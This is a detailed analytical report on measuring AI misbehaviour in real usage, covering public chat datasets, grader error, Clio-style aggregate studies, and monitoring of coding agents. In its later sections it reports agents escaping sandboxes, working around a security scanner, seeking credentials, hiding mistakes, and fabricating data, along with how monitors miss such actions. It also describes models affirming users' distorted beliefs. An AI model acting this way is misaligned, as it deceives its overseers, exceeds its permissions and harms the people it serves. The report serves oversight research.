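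A later release, WildChat-4.8M, continues to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily traffic that did not look like conversation, and uses only the data from before September 2024. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) removed explicit and adversarial conversations from WildChat before sampling 100,000 English ones, so its failure rates don't cover those kinds of conversation.

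OpenAI could test WildChat as a substitute for its private logs because it had both. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply. Forecasts based on these replies differed from the production rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. The WildChat forecasts were correct about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. When the graders could not see it either, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

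The results behind these averages vary widely. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the experiment to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task, than for the rest. Calculator hacking is one of the six, yet GPT-5.1 showed it on WildChat at about the same rate as in production. Evidently, conversations from 2023 can bring out a fault that no model had at the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to learn which faults are common in ordinary chat, but would be unwise to rely on it for agents.

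Developers do not share private logs with one another, but researchers can also use WildChat to compare their models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any reply it considered misaligned. For the 11 models with published scores from the testing program Petri, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost the same (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may pick up a tendency to serious misbehaviour, or that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework". The ranking hardly changed when they used OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead, but that does not rule out a preference shared by OpenAI's models.

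### The same graders on both sides

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 have a similar weakness. The same graders counted faults in the simulation and in production, so a mistake they make in both places does not appear as an error in the forecast. If 100 in 100,000 replies contain fabricated facts and the grader detects only 20 of them, the forecast and the production count will both be 20, although the true rate is five times higher. False alarms can also go unnoticed. If a fault occurs in 10 replies in 100,000 and the grader flags those and another 20 by mistake, both counts will be 30, and two thirds of the flags will be wrong.

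Consistent mistakes of this kind matter less when comparing models, because a grader that misses 80% of cases for both will still show which has more. The comparison fails when the grader's error rate differs between the models. OpenAI suspected this in April 2026, when the simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. Its software for removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than the other. Williams and colleagues also warn that many of the deception categories depend on reasoning that openly reveals the model's intent. If a new model's reasoning were less legible, the graders would find fewer faults in both the simulation and production, and the forecast of an improvement would seem correct.

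Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they do not report how often each one errs. Other evidence suggests the choice of grader matters. The two filters that Zhao and colleagues ran on WildChat flagged 8.1% and 6.1% of user messages, but only 3.7% were flagged by both. When the researchers read examples that only one filter had flagged, most were toxic, so each filter had missed many toxic messages.

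OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.2 also differ. In December 2025 the company reported that the model was deceptive in 1.6% of a sample of real traffic, collected by trying the model on some users before release. In the later study, the observed rates for all the deception categories add up to about 0.9% for the same model, so the share of deceptive replies was at most that. The users and definitions also differed, so differences between the graders may not explain the whole gap. A forecast that closely matched either figure would not show which is nearer the true rate.

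To settle that, people would have to read replies from the simulation and from production without knowing where each came from or how the grader had labelled it. They could check the flagged replies quickly because there are few of them, but finding the faults that the grader missed would take far longer. If a fault occurs in 10 replies in 100,000 and the grader misses half, someone who read 10,000 unflagged replies would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one.

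## Aggregate studies of users' conversations

Developers have an AI model read users' conversations and give researchers only the totals. Few companies could pay people to read ten thousand conversations for every fault they hope to find, and many users would object to strangers reading what they wrote. The best-documented system is Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works and estimates that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

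### One quiz question, from message to category

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with public conversations from WildChat. One user asked which of several things "was NOT an issue that the Colonists had with England (1 Point)". The "(1 Point)" suggests that the user copied the question from a graded quiz.

Clio starts with a facet, Anthropic's term for a question that a researcher wants answered about every conversation. Here the researchers asked what the user wanted overall. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the conversation and writes an answer of at most two sentences, with instructions to leave out names and other identifying details. It wrote that this user wanted answers to multiple-choice questions about the colonies and their relationship with England. Ordinary software computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

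Next, Clio groups similar answers. Another model converts each answer into 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then picks *k* central points, assigns every answer to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its answers, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of *k* secret because an abuser could use them to work out how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

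Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. For each remaining group, a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads 50 answers from inside it and the 50 closest from outside, and writes a name and a two-sentence description. A further model reads the descriptions and removes any group whose description contains private information. Clio also sorts the groups into broader ones, so the quiz question appears at three levels:

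- "Answer or create multiple-choice questions on historical and political topics"
- "Create or answer multiple-choice questions on various subjects"
- "Assist with academic writing, research, and educational content development"

The first step removed the hint that someone was taking a quiz. None of the three names shows whether the model answered correctly or helped someone cheat. To find out, a researcher would have to start again with a different question.

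### How often the categories are right

Anthropic's researchers checked samples of Clio's work by hand, and also ran it on invented conversations whose topics they already knew.

| Test | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the summary accurate? | 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as possibly harmful | 96% accurate |
| Does the conversation belong in its group? | 5,904 assignments to 183 groups | About 3% did not clearly belong |
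| Does Clio recover ordinary topics? | 19,476 invented conversations | 94% correct |
| Does Clio recover harmful topics? | 19,488 invented conversations | 84% correct |

Claude wrote the invented conversations in 15 languages, and Clio's accuracy on ordinary topics was above 92% in each, compared with 5% for guessing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower score on harmful topics partly to Claude's evasiveness about them and partly to overlapping categories, such as conspiracy theories and false health claims. When Clio summarized real conversations, its main mistake was leaving out some of the requests in a long exchange. The summary then usually kept the more harmful requests, which would make a sample look slightly more harmful than it was.

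All of these group tests concern topics. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the figures in support of categories that describe the model's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the original study did not validate those categories. Tamkin and colleagues found that just over 10% of a million conversations from October 2024 were about building web and mobile applications. That figure is better supported than any Clio figure for how often Claude flatters people.

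### Misuse and mistaken safety flags

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that someone was coordinating them, and removed them. Clio also found accounts that used one elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Several of these schemes used formats that a simple text search would have missed.

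For such investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the privacy check on descriptions, and a few authorised employees can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic also used Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity it removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. Clio is less useful against a lone abuser because it finds patterns and could easily miss a single conversation in which someone did something extremely dangerous.

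Clio can also reveal mistakes by safety classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 500,000 conversations from autumn 2024 on a scale from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). They compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the filters had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the filters had wrongly flagged job applications, perhaps because these are full of personal details. The filters had also wrongly flagged statistics about sword damage in the game Dungeons & Dragons, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

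This comparison treats the model's rating as correct. In the sample of 200 conversations, the ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of human reviewers, which is good but not perfect. When the filter and the rating disagree, at least one is wrong, but it is unclear which. A filter that flags a fictional sword is clearly wrong. People disagree much more about role-play, so the 31% is weaker evidence of a fault in the filter. Claude may also have refused some of the requests that the filters missed.

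### Faults that show in the user's mood

Most of these groups describe what users do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find what the model does wrong, starting from users' reactions. Sheahan, a researcher at OpenAI, had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood worsened, using only conversations from people whose settings allowed it. The AI models then judged whether ChatGPT had done something to cause the change, and grouped the faults they found by theme.

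One user felt a strong earthquake and asked ChatGPT where its epicentre was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, named the wrong earthquake, and insisted on its answer when the user questioned it. Another user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT did not ask which and wrote code that deleted whole rows. The user reported that all the data had gone. A grader who read only the code might have seen nothing wrong with it. OpenAI's deployment simulation would have had the same difficulty because it stops after one reply.

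Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Sheahan does not give the number of conversations compared or the rate in either group. The rates could be 1% and 2%, or 20% and 40%, so the ratio does not show how common violations are. An upset user is still a useful clue about where to look for them. The ratio could be too high if the judges knew which users were upset and looked harder for faults in those conversations, and Sheahan does not describe any precaution against this.

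Sheahan checked the judges' severity scores against human experts' labels on a test set with extra examples of bad behaviour. GPT-5's scores were closer to the experts' labels than those of the older models o3 and o1. The judges also detected known differences between OpenAI's models, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone compared with GPT-4o. This is reassuring, but a difference that users have already complained about is easier to confirm than a fault nobody has noticed.

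Sheahan reports that the judges found some faults that users seemed not to notice. But the search began with users whose mood had worsened, so it would miss someone who left the conversation happily believing something false.

### Harm that users may welcome

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji and colleagues, as evidence that people rely on AI assistants for help with decisions at work. A usage study can measure how often people ask for such help, but not how the advice affects them. Sharma and colleagues therefore asked whether a conversation could lead a person to false beliefs, to moral judgements that are not really their own, or to actions that do not fit their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" rather than disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows a person's values or what they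 did next.

One study examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential harm, and for conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a personal crisis. When Opus rated the potential for harm moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

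| What the model found | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted and acted on a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Severe vulnerability in the user | About 0.3% |

In one group of severe cases, users believed that people were persecuting them. Claude told them they were right, with words such as "CONFIRMED", and their stories grew more elaborate. The most common way beliefs could become distorted was through Claude agreeing with what the user already believed, and Claude rarely invented things outright. In another group, users regretted sending partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and some later wrote, "It wasn't me".

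The rates depend heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software, which made up roughly 40% of the traffic. The same model would therefore have a higher overall rate on a service with fewer programmers.

Classification errors could distort a figure as small as 0.076%. The first model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation test, so the study missed some cases. False alarms could matter more. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of the figure. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A classifier that always answered "mild"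 would be within one level for every conversation except the severe ones.

The written descriptions revealed one clear error. Opus was supposed to find users who treated Claude as an authority over them, but in some of the conversations it flagged, users made Claude call them "Master". Sharma and colleagues rightly say that the study gives a broad picture and that readers should not treat its rates as precise. The examples are good evidence that these harms occur, and the difference between personal and technical subjects is probably too large for classification errors to explain.

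The study also used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, which Anthropic keeps for longer than ordinary conversations. Users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. The share was also above average where users had visibly adopted false beliefs. It was well below average where they had acted against their own values, often because they regretted what they had done. Training a model simply to earn good ratings could make some of these problems worse. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering behaviour. Choosing the replies it preferred did not make the behaviour much more or less common.

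The potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the rise took several months. The people who give ratings may have changed too. If newer models make fewer simple mistakes, for example, fewer people will rate a conversation to complain about one, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of those rated.

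### Outside researchers and a company's data

Anthropic's employees chose the questions in most of this work on Claude. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups choose their own questions, in what it believed were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. The groups were a language technology laboratory at Stanford; the Human Information Processing Lab, a psychology laboratory at Oxford; and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

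| | Stanford | Oxford | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | How people and Claude divide work | How people feel while using Claude | Time saved by programming agents |
| Sample | 249,834 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations |
| Groups Anthropic redacted or removed | 1.9% | 3.33%, plus one whole question | 1.8% |
| Share of conversations in them | 4.28% | 3.85% | 2.96% |
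| Results when Anthropic announced the pilot | Full paper | Preliminary | Preliminary |

Each research team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic's staff helped adapt them for Clio. Anthropic then ran the studies on its own servers, paid for them, and checked the descriptions of all the groups of conversations before releasing any. Its contracts let it review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people break its rules, but they did not let it block a finding for being embarrassing. Anthropic asked the researchers to correct some of their descriptions of its method. It has since published the aggregate data, after privacy specialists at Imperial College London tested it.

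Anthropic says that it left most descriptions of misuse in the data and redacted only those that showed how users had evaded its safeguards. The Stanford paper *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the missing material as conversations that did not comply with Anthropic's usage policies. Anyone who wants to use the data to study misuse would assume from the Stanford paper that the misuse had been removed, but on Anthropic's account much of it is still there.

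Shao and colleagues found that 56% of the conversations they could assess involved work that was consequential or high-stakes, meaning it affected other people, was hard to undo, or could do serious damage. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes work, at about 24%. High-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for trivial ones. Anthropic's announcement described the main result as "over half of Claude conversations", but 34% of the conversations contained no task to assess. If the 56% applies only to the remaining 66%, the share of all conversations is about 37%.

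The study also found that people directed the work in 72% of conversations and that Claude worked largely on its own in 18%. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding, and users tried to recover from it in 78.7% of those. Shao and colleagues conclude that people mostly work actively with AI rather than simply deferring to it.

In Oxford's early results, users were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. Cheerful users may also draw warmer replies from Claude, so this does not show that warmth cheers people up. The same model judged both sides of each conversation, so its impression of one side could have influenced its label for the other.

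METR had Claude estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, and compared those estimates with how long the tasks took with different Claude models. Its preliminary finding is that newer models save considerably more time. Claude's estimates correlated with completion times that METR already had from an earlier study of programmers. However, estimates that were always double the true times would also correlate perfectly with them, so the correlation alone cannot establish how much time people save.

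### Errors that begin with the question

A model that must answer a question about every conversation will answer even when a conversation contains no relevant evidence. Anthropic gives the invented example of a study that asks for each user's attitude to running. Claude might infer that a user who asked for book recommendations prefers sedentary activities and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, if a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something wrong in all of them, and the totals will make it look as if Claude always misbehaves.

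The remedy is to allow an answer such as "nothing notable", or to select the relevant conversations with a separate classifier first. Sharma and colleagues did both, so their rates largely avoid this fault. Their written descriptions are more open to exaggeration, because Clio's standard instructions tell the model to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps investigators but makes ordinary events sound worse than they were. According to Anthropic, the model can label legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A group's name may therefore fit its worst conversation much better than a typical one.

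Small changes in a question's wording can also move conversations from one category to another. Anthropic removed one of Oxford's questions from the results because it strongly suspected that poor phrasing had produced misleading descriptions. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not do this on Claude's data because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. They tried out their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the conversations and check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's data, which contains less casual and creative use.

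Such checks can prove little, as the Stanford team's work shows. For each question, Shao and colleagues compared a model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched only 56% of the time at first, so the team reworded the questions until they matched every time. Even if the team had not used those ten conversations to reword the questions, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. The team also ran the questions on 10,000 more WildChat conversations, but tested only whether the answers were spread across the categories, not whether they were correct.

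Group sizes are also uncertain because two runs of Clio on the same conversations produce different groups, and one topic may be split between several groups because the model described it in different words. Clio puts each conversation into only one group for each question, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover more than one topic. Anthropic therefore recommends fixed categories for measuring how common something is, and open-ended groups for understanding what those categories contain.

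Outsiders who doubt a label in these studies cannot check it against the original text. The problem also arises outside Anthropic. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) analyzed requests to Google's image model Nano Banana without access to individual conversations or images. It used a system called Urania, which groups conversations and applies multiple-choice questions to them under strict mathematical limits on what the results can reveal. These limits protect users, but they also make it harder to discover that a question was badly worded.

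### Missing users and company discretion

The published studies of Claude leave out business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches the model through the API. Shao and colleagues draw conclusions about "the workforce", but their sample excludes people who use Claude through an employer's business plan, and all conversations in Claude Code and Cowork. Employees whose managers set rules for using AI may well behave differently from people with personal accounts. METR's sample came only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and programmers who work on confidential code have a reason to refuse.

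How a company samples conversations can also change the result. Tamkin and colleagues picked conversations at random for some of their studies. For others, they picked Claude's replies at random and used the conversations containing them, which made long conversations more likely to be selected. If long conversations go wrong more often, the second method will produce a higher fault rate for the same traffic.

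Critics complain that AI companies decide which results the public sees, and the companies' own researchers concede much of this. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages developers from publishing usage data even when it would serve the public. They also cite a 2024 paper by Gabriel Nicholas that calls for researchers to have access to such data. Anthropic says that companies' analyses "often answer the lab's questions" rather than outsiders'. In its sentiment study, for example, OpenAI could have published how often ChatGPT broke its rules, but it released only a ratio.

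Anthropic's pilot was an improvement because outsiders chose the questions and anyone can now reanalyse the totals. But Anthropic chose groups it knew and trusted, and its staff made the final decision on what data to share. It has not yet decided how far to expand the programme, and the pilot does not oblige other developers to start their own.

Researchers can also get conversations directly from users instead of from the AI companies. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data company paid volunteers to contribute their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. The researchers received the text without direct identifiers and could check their labels against it, which the Stanford and Oxford teams could not do with Claude's conversations. Volunteers are also an unusual sample, because people with something embarrassing in their history have good reason not to take part.

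## Continuous review of what AI agents do

An agent can break an instruction without taking any step that looks wrong. If the furniture shop's agent pays two refunds of 42 euros for the same lamp, a check on individual payments passes both because each is below the shop's 50-euro limit. A reviewer who reads the whole trajectory sees that the customer received 84 euros and that nobody approved it. Context can also show that a suspicious step was harmless, such as when an agent deletes a folder that it created an hour earlier for temporary files.

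Many safety controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user about others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that this is not enough for agents that work alone for hours or days, and a reviewer must also consider what outcome a sequence of actions is leading to.

The reviewer also needs to read text that the user may never see. On long tasks, a model writes summaries of its work and continues from them. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* describes an agent that could not find some historical data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol. In its summary, the agent proposed to invent plausible values and to tell the user only if asked. OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during that training, and in 0.27% of those it monitored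 during the training of the later GPT-6 Astra. Both rates come from training, so they do not show how often the models do this for customers.

### OpenAI's review of its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can reach some of the company's internal systems, including the code behind its safeguards. In March 2026 the company described how it reviews what these agents do. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session's messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results within 30 minutes of the session ending. It gives suspicious cases a category and a severity level and sends only those cases to human reviewers.

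| Measure | Figure reported by Tarre |
|---|---|
| Period | Five months |
| Trajectories monitored | Tens of millions |
| Traffic outside the review | Less than 0.1% |
| Real conversations at the highest severity | None |
| Conversations at moderate severity | About 1,000, many of them deliberate tests |

OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The count of zero covers only alerts, so it would not include a case the monitor missed. Only a small share of traffic goes unreviewed, but 0.1% of 10 million trajectories is still 10,000. Most of the unreviewed traffic comes from bespoke or local setups, where agents may behave differently.

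The alerts also helped OpenAI find the causes of incidents. One agent received the message "Access is denied" and tried several ways around the restriction before it switched to a permitted method. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged this, and rewrote them. Similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop. OpenAI concluded that its agents were sometimes too eager to finish a task, and found no evidence of aims beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

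That conclusion depends partly on the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than reading only its actions and outputs. But the recorded reasoning may not show what drove an action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

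A review that starts when the session ends cannot stop anything the agent does during the session. If an agent breaks a rule in the first hour of a ten-hour task, the alert may come more than nine hours later. OpenAI told Tarre's readers that a shorter delay would improve security, and that the monitor might eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

### A hundred violations in ten million

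When violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise far more false alerts than true ones. Suppose that 10 million trajectories contain 100 violations, and that a monitor catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless trajectories. It would classify about 99.9% of all trajectories correctly, but it would raise about 10,000 false alerts and only 90 true ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. At five minutes per alert, one person would need about 21 working weeks to review them all.

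Let *π* be the prevalence of violations, *c* the share of violations that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless trajectories that it wrongly flags. The share of alerts that are real is

*πc* / [*πc* + (1 − *π*)*f*].

Here *π* is 0.00001, a hundredth of *f*, so false alerts far outnumber true ones. Catching every violation would add only ten true alerts. Reducing false alerts makes a much larger difference to the people who read the alerts, as the table shows for a monitor that still catches 90% of violations.

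| Harmless trajectories wrongly flagged | False alerts | All alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 10,090 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8.3% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 190 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 100 | 90% |

OpenAI's monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of trajectories. That is at most 0.01% of trajectories, counting both true and false alerts, so its false-alarm rate at that severity must have been below 0.1%. The low number of alerts kept the workload manageable, but a developer can always get fewer alerts by setting a stricter threshold, which usually misses more violations.

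A second automated check can remove false alarms using fewer resources than human review. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers that come before any human response. According to BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the first layer looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine the model's reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person should intervene.

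Suppose a second check in the example dismissed 99% of the false alerts and kept 95% of the true ones. People would then receive about 100 false alerts and 85 or 86 true ones, which one person could read in two days. The system would miss 14 or 15 violations instead of ten, because the second check would dismiss four or five true alerts and, since it reviews only flagged trajectories, could not recover the ten violations the first check missed. The benefit could be smaller in practice if both checks use similar models, because an innocent action that misled the first may well mislead the second.

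### Violations that nobody noticed

OpenAI also said that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as some they did not report. This is encouraging, but it does not show how much the monitor missed, because employees can report only what they notice.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 violations, 50 are obvious, such as deleting a colleague's files, and 950 are quiet, such as reading a document without permission. Employees report 20 of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 50 obvious violations and none of the quiet ones. It has therefore caught every violation that employees reported and 30 that they didn't, but missed 95% of the total. Even if the 20 reports had been a random sample of all violations, catching all 20 would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 14%.

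According to Tarre, OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Reading unflagged trajectories would take even longer than checking a grader's unflagged replies. If 10 million trajectories contained ten missed violations, someone who read 100,000 at random would have about a 10% chance of finding any. Auditors could improve their chances by reading more of the sessions where violations are likely, such as those where a system denied the agent access, but they would learn little about the other sessions.

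The alternative is to stage violations and count how many the monitor catches. The moderate alerts that came from deliberate tests show that the monitor catches some staged violations, but calculating a detection rate also requires the number of attempts. In a separate test, an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and OpenAI's latest monitor caught every case. OpenAI cautioned that this test was easier for the monitor than real work in several respects. Its October post lists audits of current traffic alongside staged attacks and replays of old incidents. This is the right combination because real cases are scarce, and the staged ones that can supplement them are plentiful but artificial.

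A clean count also doesn't cover records that the monitor never read. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes cases in which OpenAI's models hid mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, or uploaded files to the public internet. The earliest dates from October 2025. Most arose in training and evaluation, outside the internal coding work that the March figures covered, and OpenAI admitted that its controls had not been enough to catch them. Mediafax reports that OpenAI took ten days to discover one incident from May 2026 and 22 days to discover another from July. OpenAI warned readers not to treat the six cases as a measure of how often such incidents happen.

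By October, OpenAI had extended its monitoring to all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training by trial and reward) of its most advanced models. The delays had also shrunk. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. BusinessToday reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI has conceded that early signals could have triggered a faster response when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a replay of the July records, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. The September alert is better evidence of how the monitor performs, because developers can adjust a monitor to an incident they already know about.

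### The model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff

OpenAI's July 2026 account describes a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. While a limited group of staff was using the model under monitoring, it began to misbehave in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

In one internal evaluation, the model was told to find a faster way to train a small language model and to post the result only on Slack, the company's internal chat. It found one, but then followed the public benchmark's instructions, which were to submit the result on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and published the result. Earlier models had given up at that point.

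OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it, and six later record submissions cited it. The leak did little damage because it exposed only a training method. A leak of customers' data would have been just as hard to reverse, so a review after publication is sometimes too late.

In another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that ran the evaluation. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model got past it through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. It stated to the user and in its reasoning that it was working around the scanner. Checking each step separately did not reveal the workaround, but anyone who read the whole trajectory would have recognized it.

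OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this model to follow them throughout. A new monitor reads the trajectory during the session and can pause the work and alert the user. The user also gets a better view of what the agent has done, and can let it continue if the alarm was false.

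This is clearly better than starting the review after the session, but it leaves an important decision to a user who wants the task finished. After several false alarms, that user may dismiss the next alert without reading it. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less often.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it published no counts. The model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some of the replays may not have tested the monitor.

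The low-severity label is also lenient. In one missed case, the model looked for a lost resource by logging in to other machines assigned to the same employee, and tried and failed to log in to colleagues' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Neither case caused much harm, mainly because the attempts failed. A severity scale meant to predict future harm should give more weight to what the agent tried to do.

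OpenAI then restored limited access, and after several weeks it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the company's decision to withdraw the model but objected that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The objection is reasonable because OpenAI used the same incidents to build its tests and improve its safeguards, so a fall in alerts could mean either that the model behaves better or that its remaining faults no longer resemble the old ones. OpenAI's answer is that developers should release a model to a few people first, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. That approach allowed OpenAI to find the problems while few people had access, but it did not prevent the leak to GitHub.

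### How ordinary users supervise Claude Code

Most users of agents have no security team to read their alerts, and they supervise the work themselves. Anthropic used Clio to study how they do this, and its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that a Claude Code turn typically lasts about 45 seconds before the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

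New users let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic infers that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

The explanation is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance. Of the interruptions in Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than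 twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from beginning to end because Claude Code is its own product, but it has no reliable way to do this for agents that other companies build on its API. It therefore had Claude assess 998,481 tool calls individually, each with its accompanying instructions and history. About 80% appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The first two figures are probably too high because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic also could not tell which actions were real and which belonged to tests.

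These figures do not show how often agents break instructions. If the sample included the furniture shop's second refund of 42 euros, but the first had gone through a separate request, the second would look routine. OpenAI has since begun to monitor all tool use by outside customers of GPT-6 Astra, with a system similar to its internal one. That system will probably have the same problem when a customer's software splits a task across several requests.

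Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, but to about 12 for experts and five for novices, so the agent did the most between checks for the users best able to judge its work.

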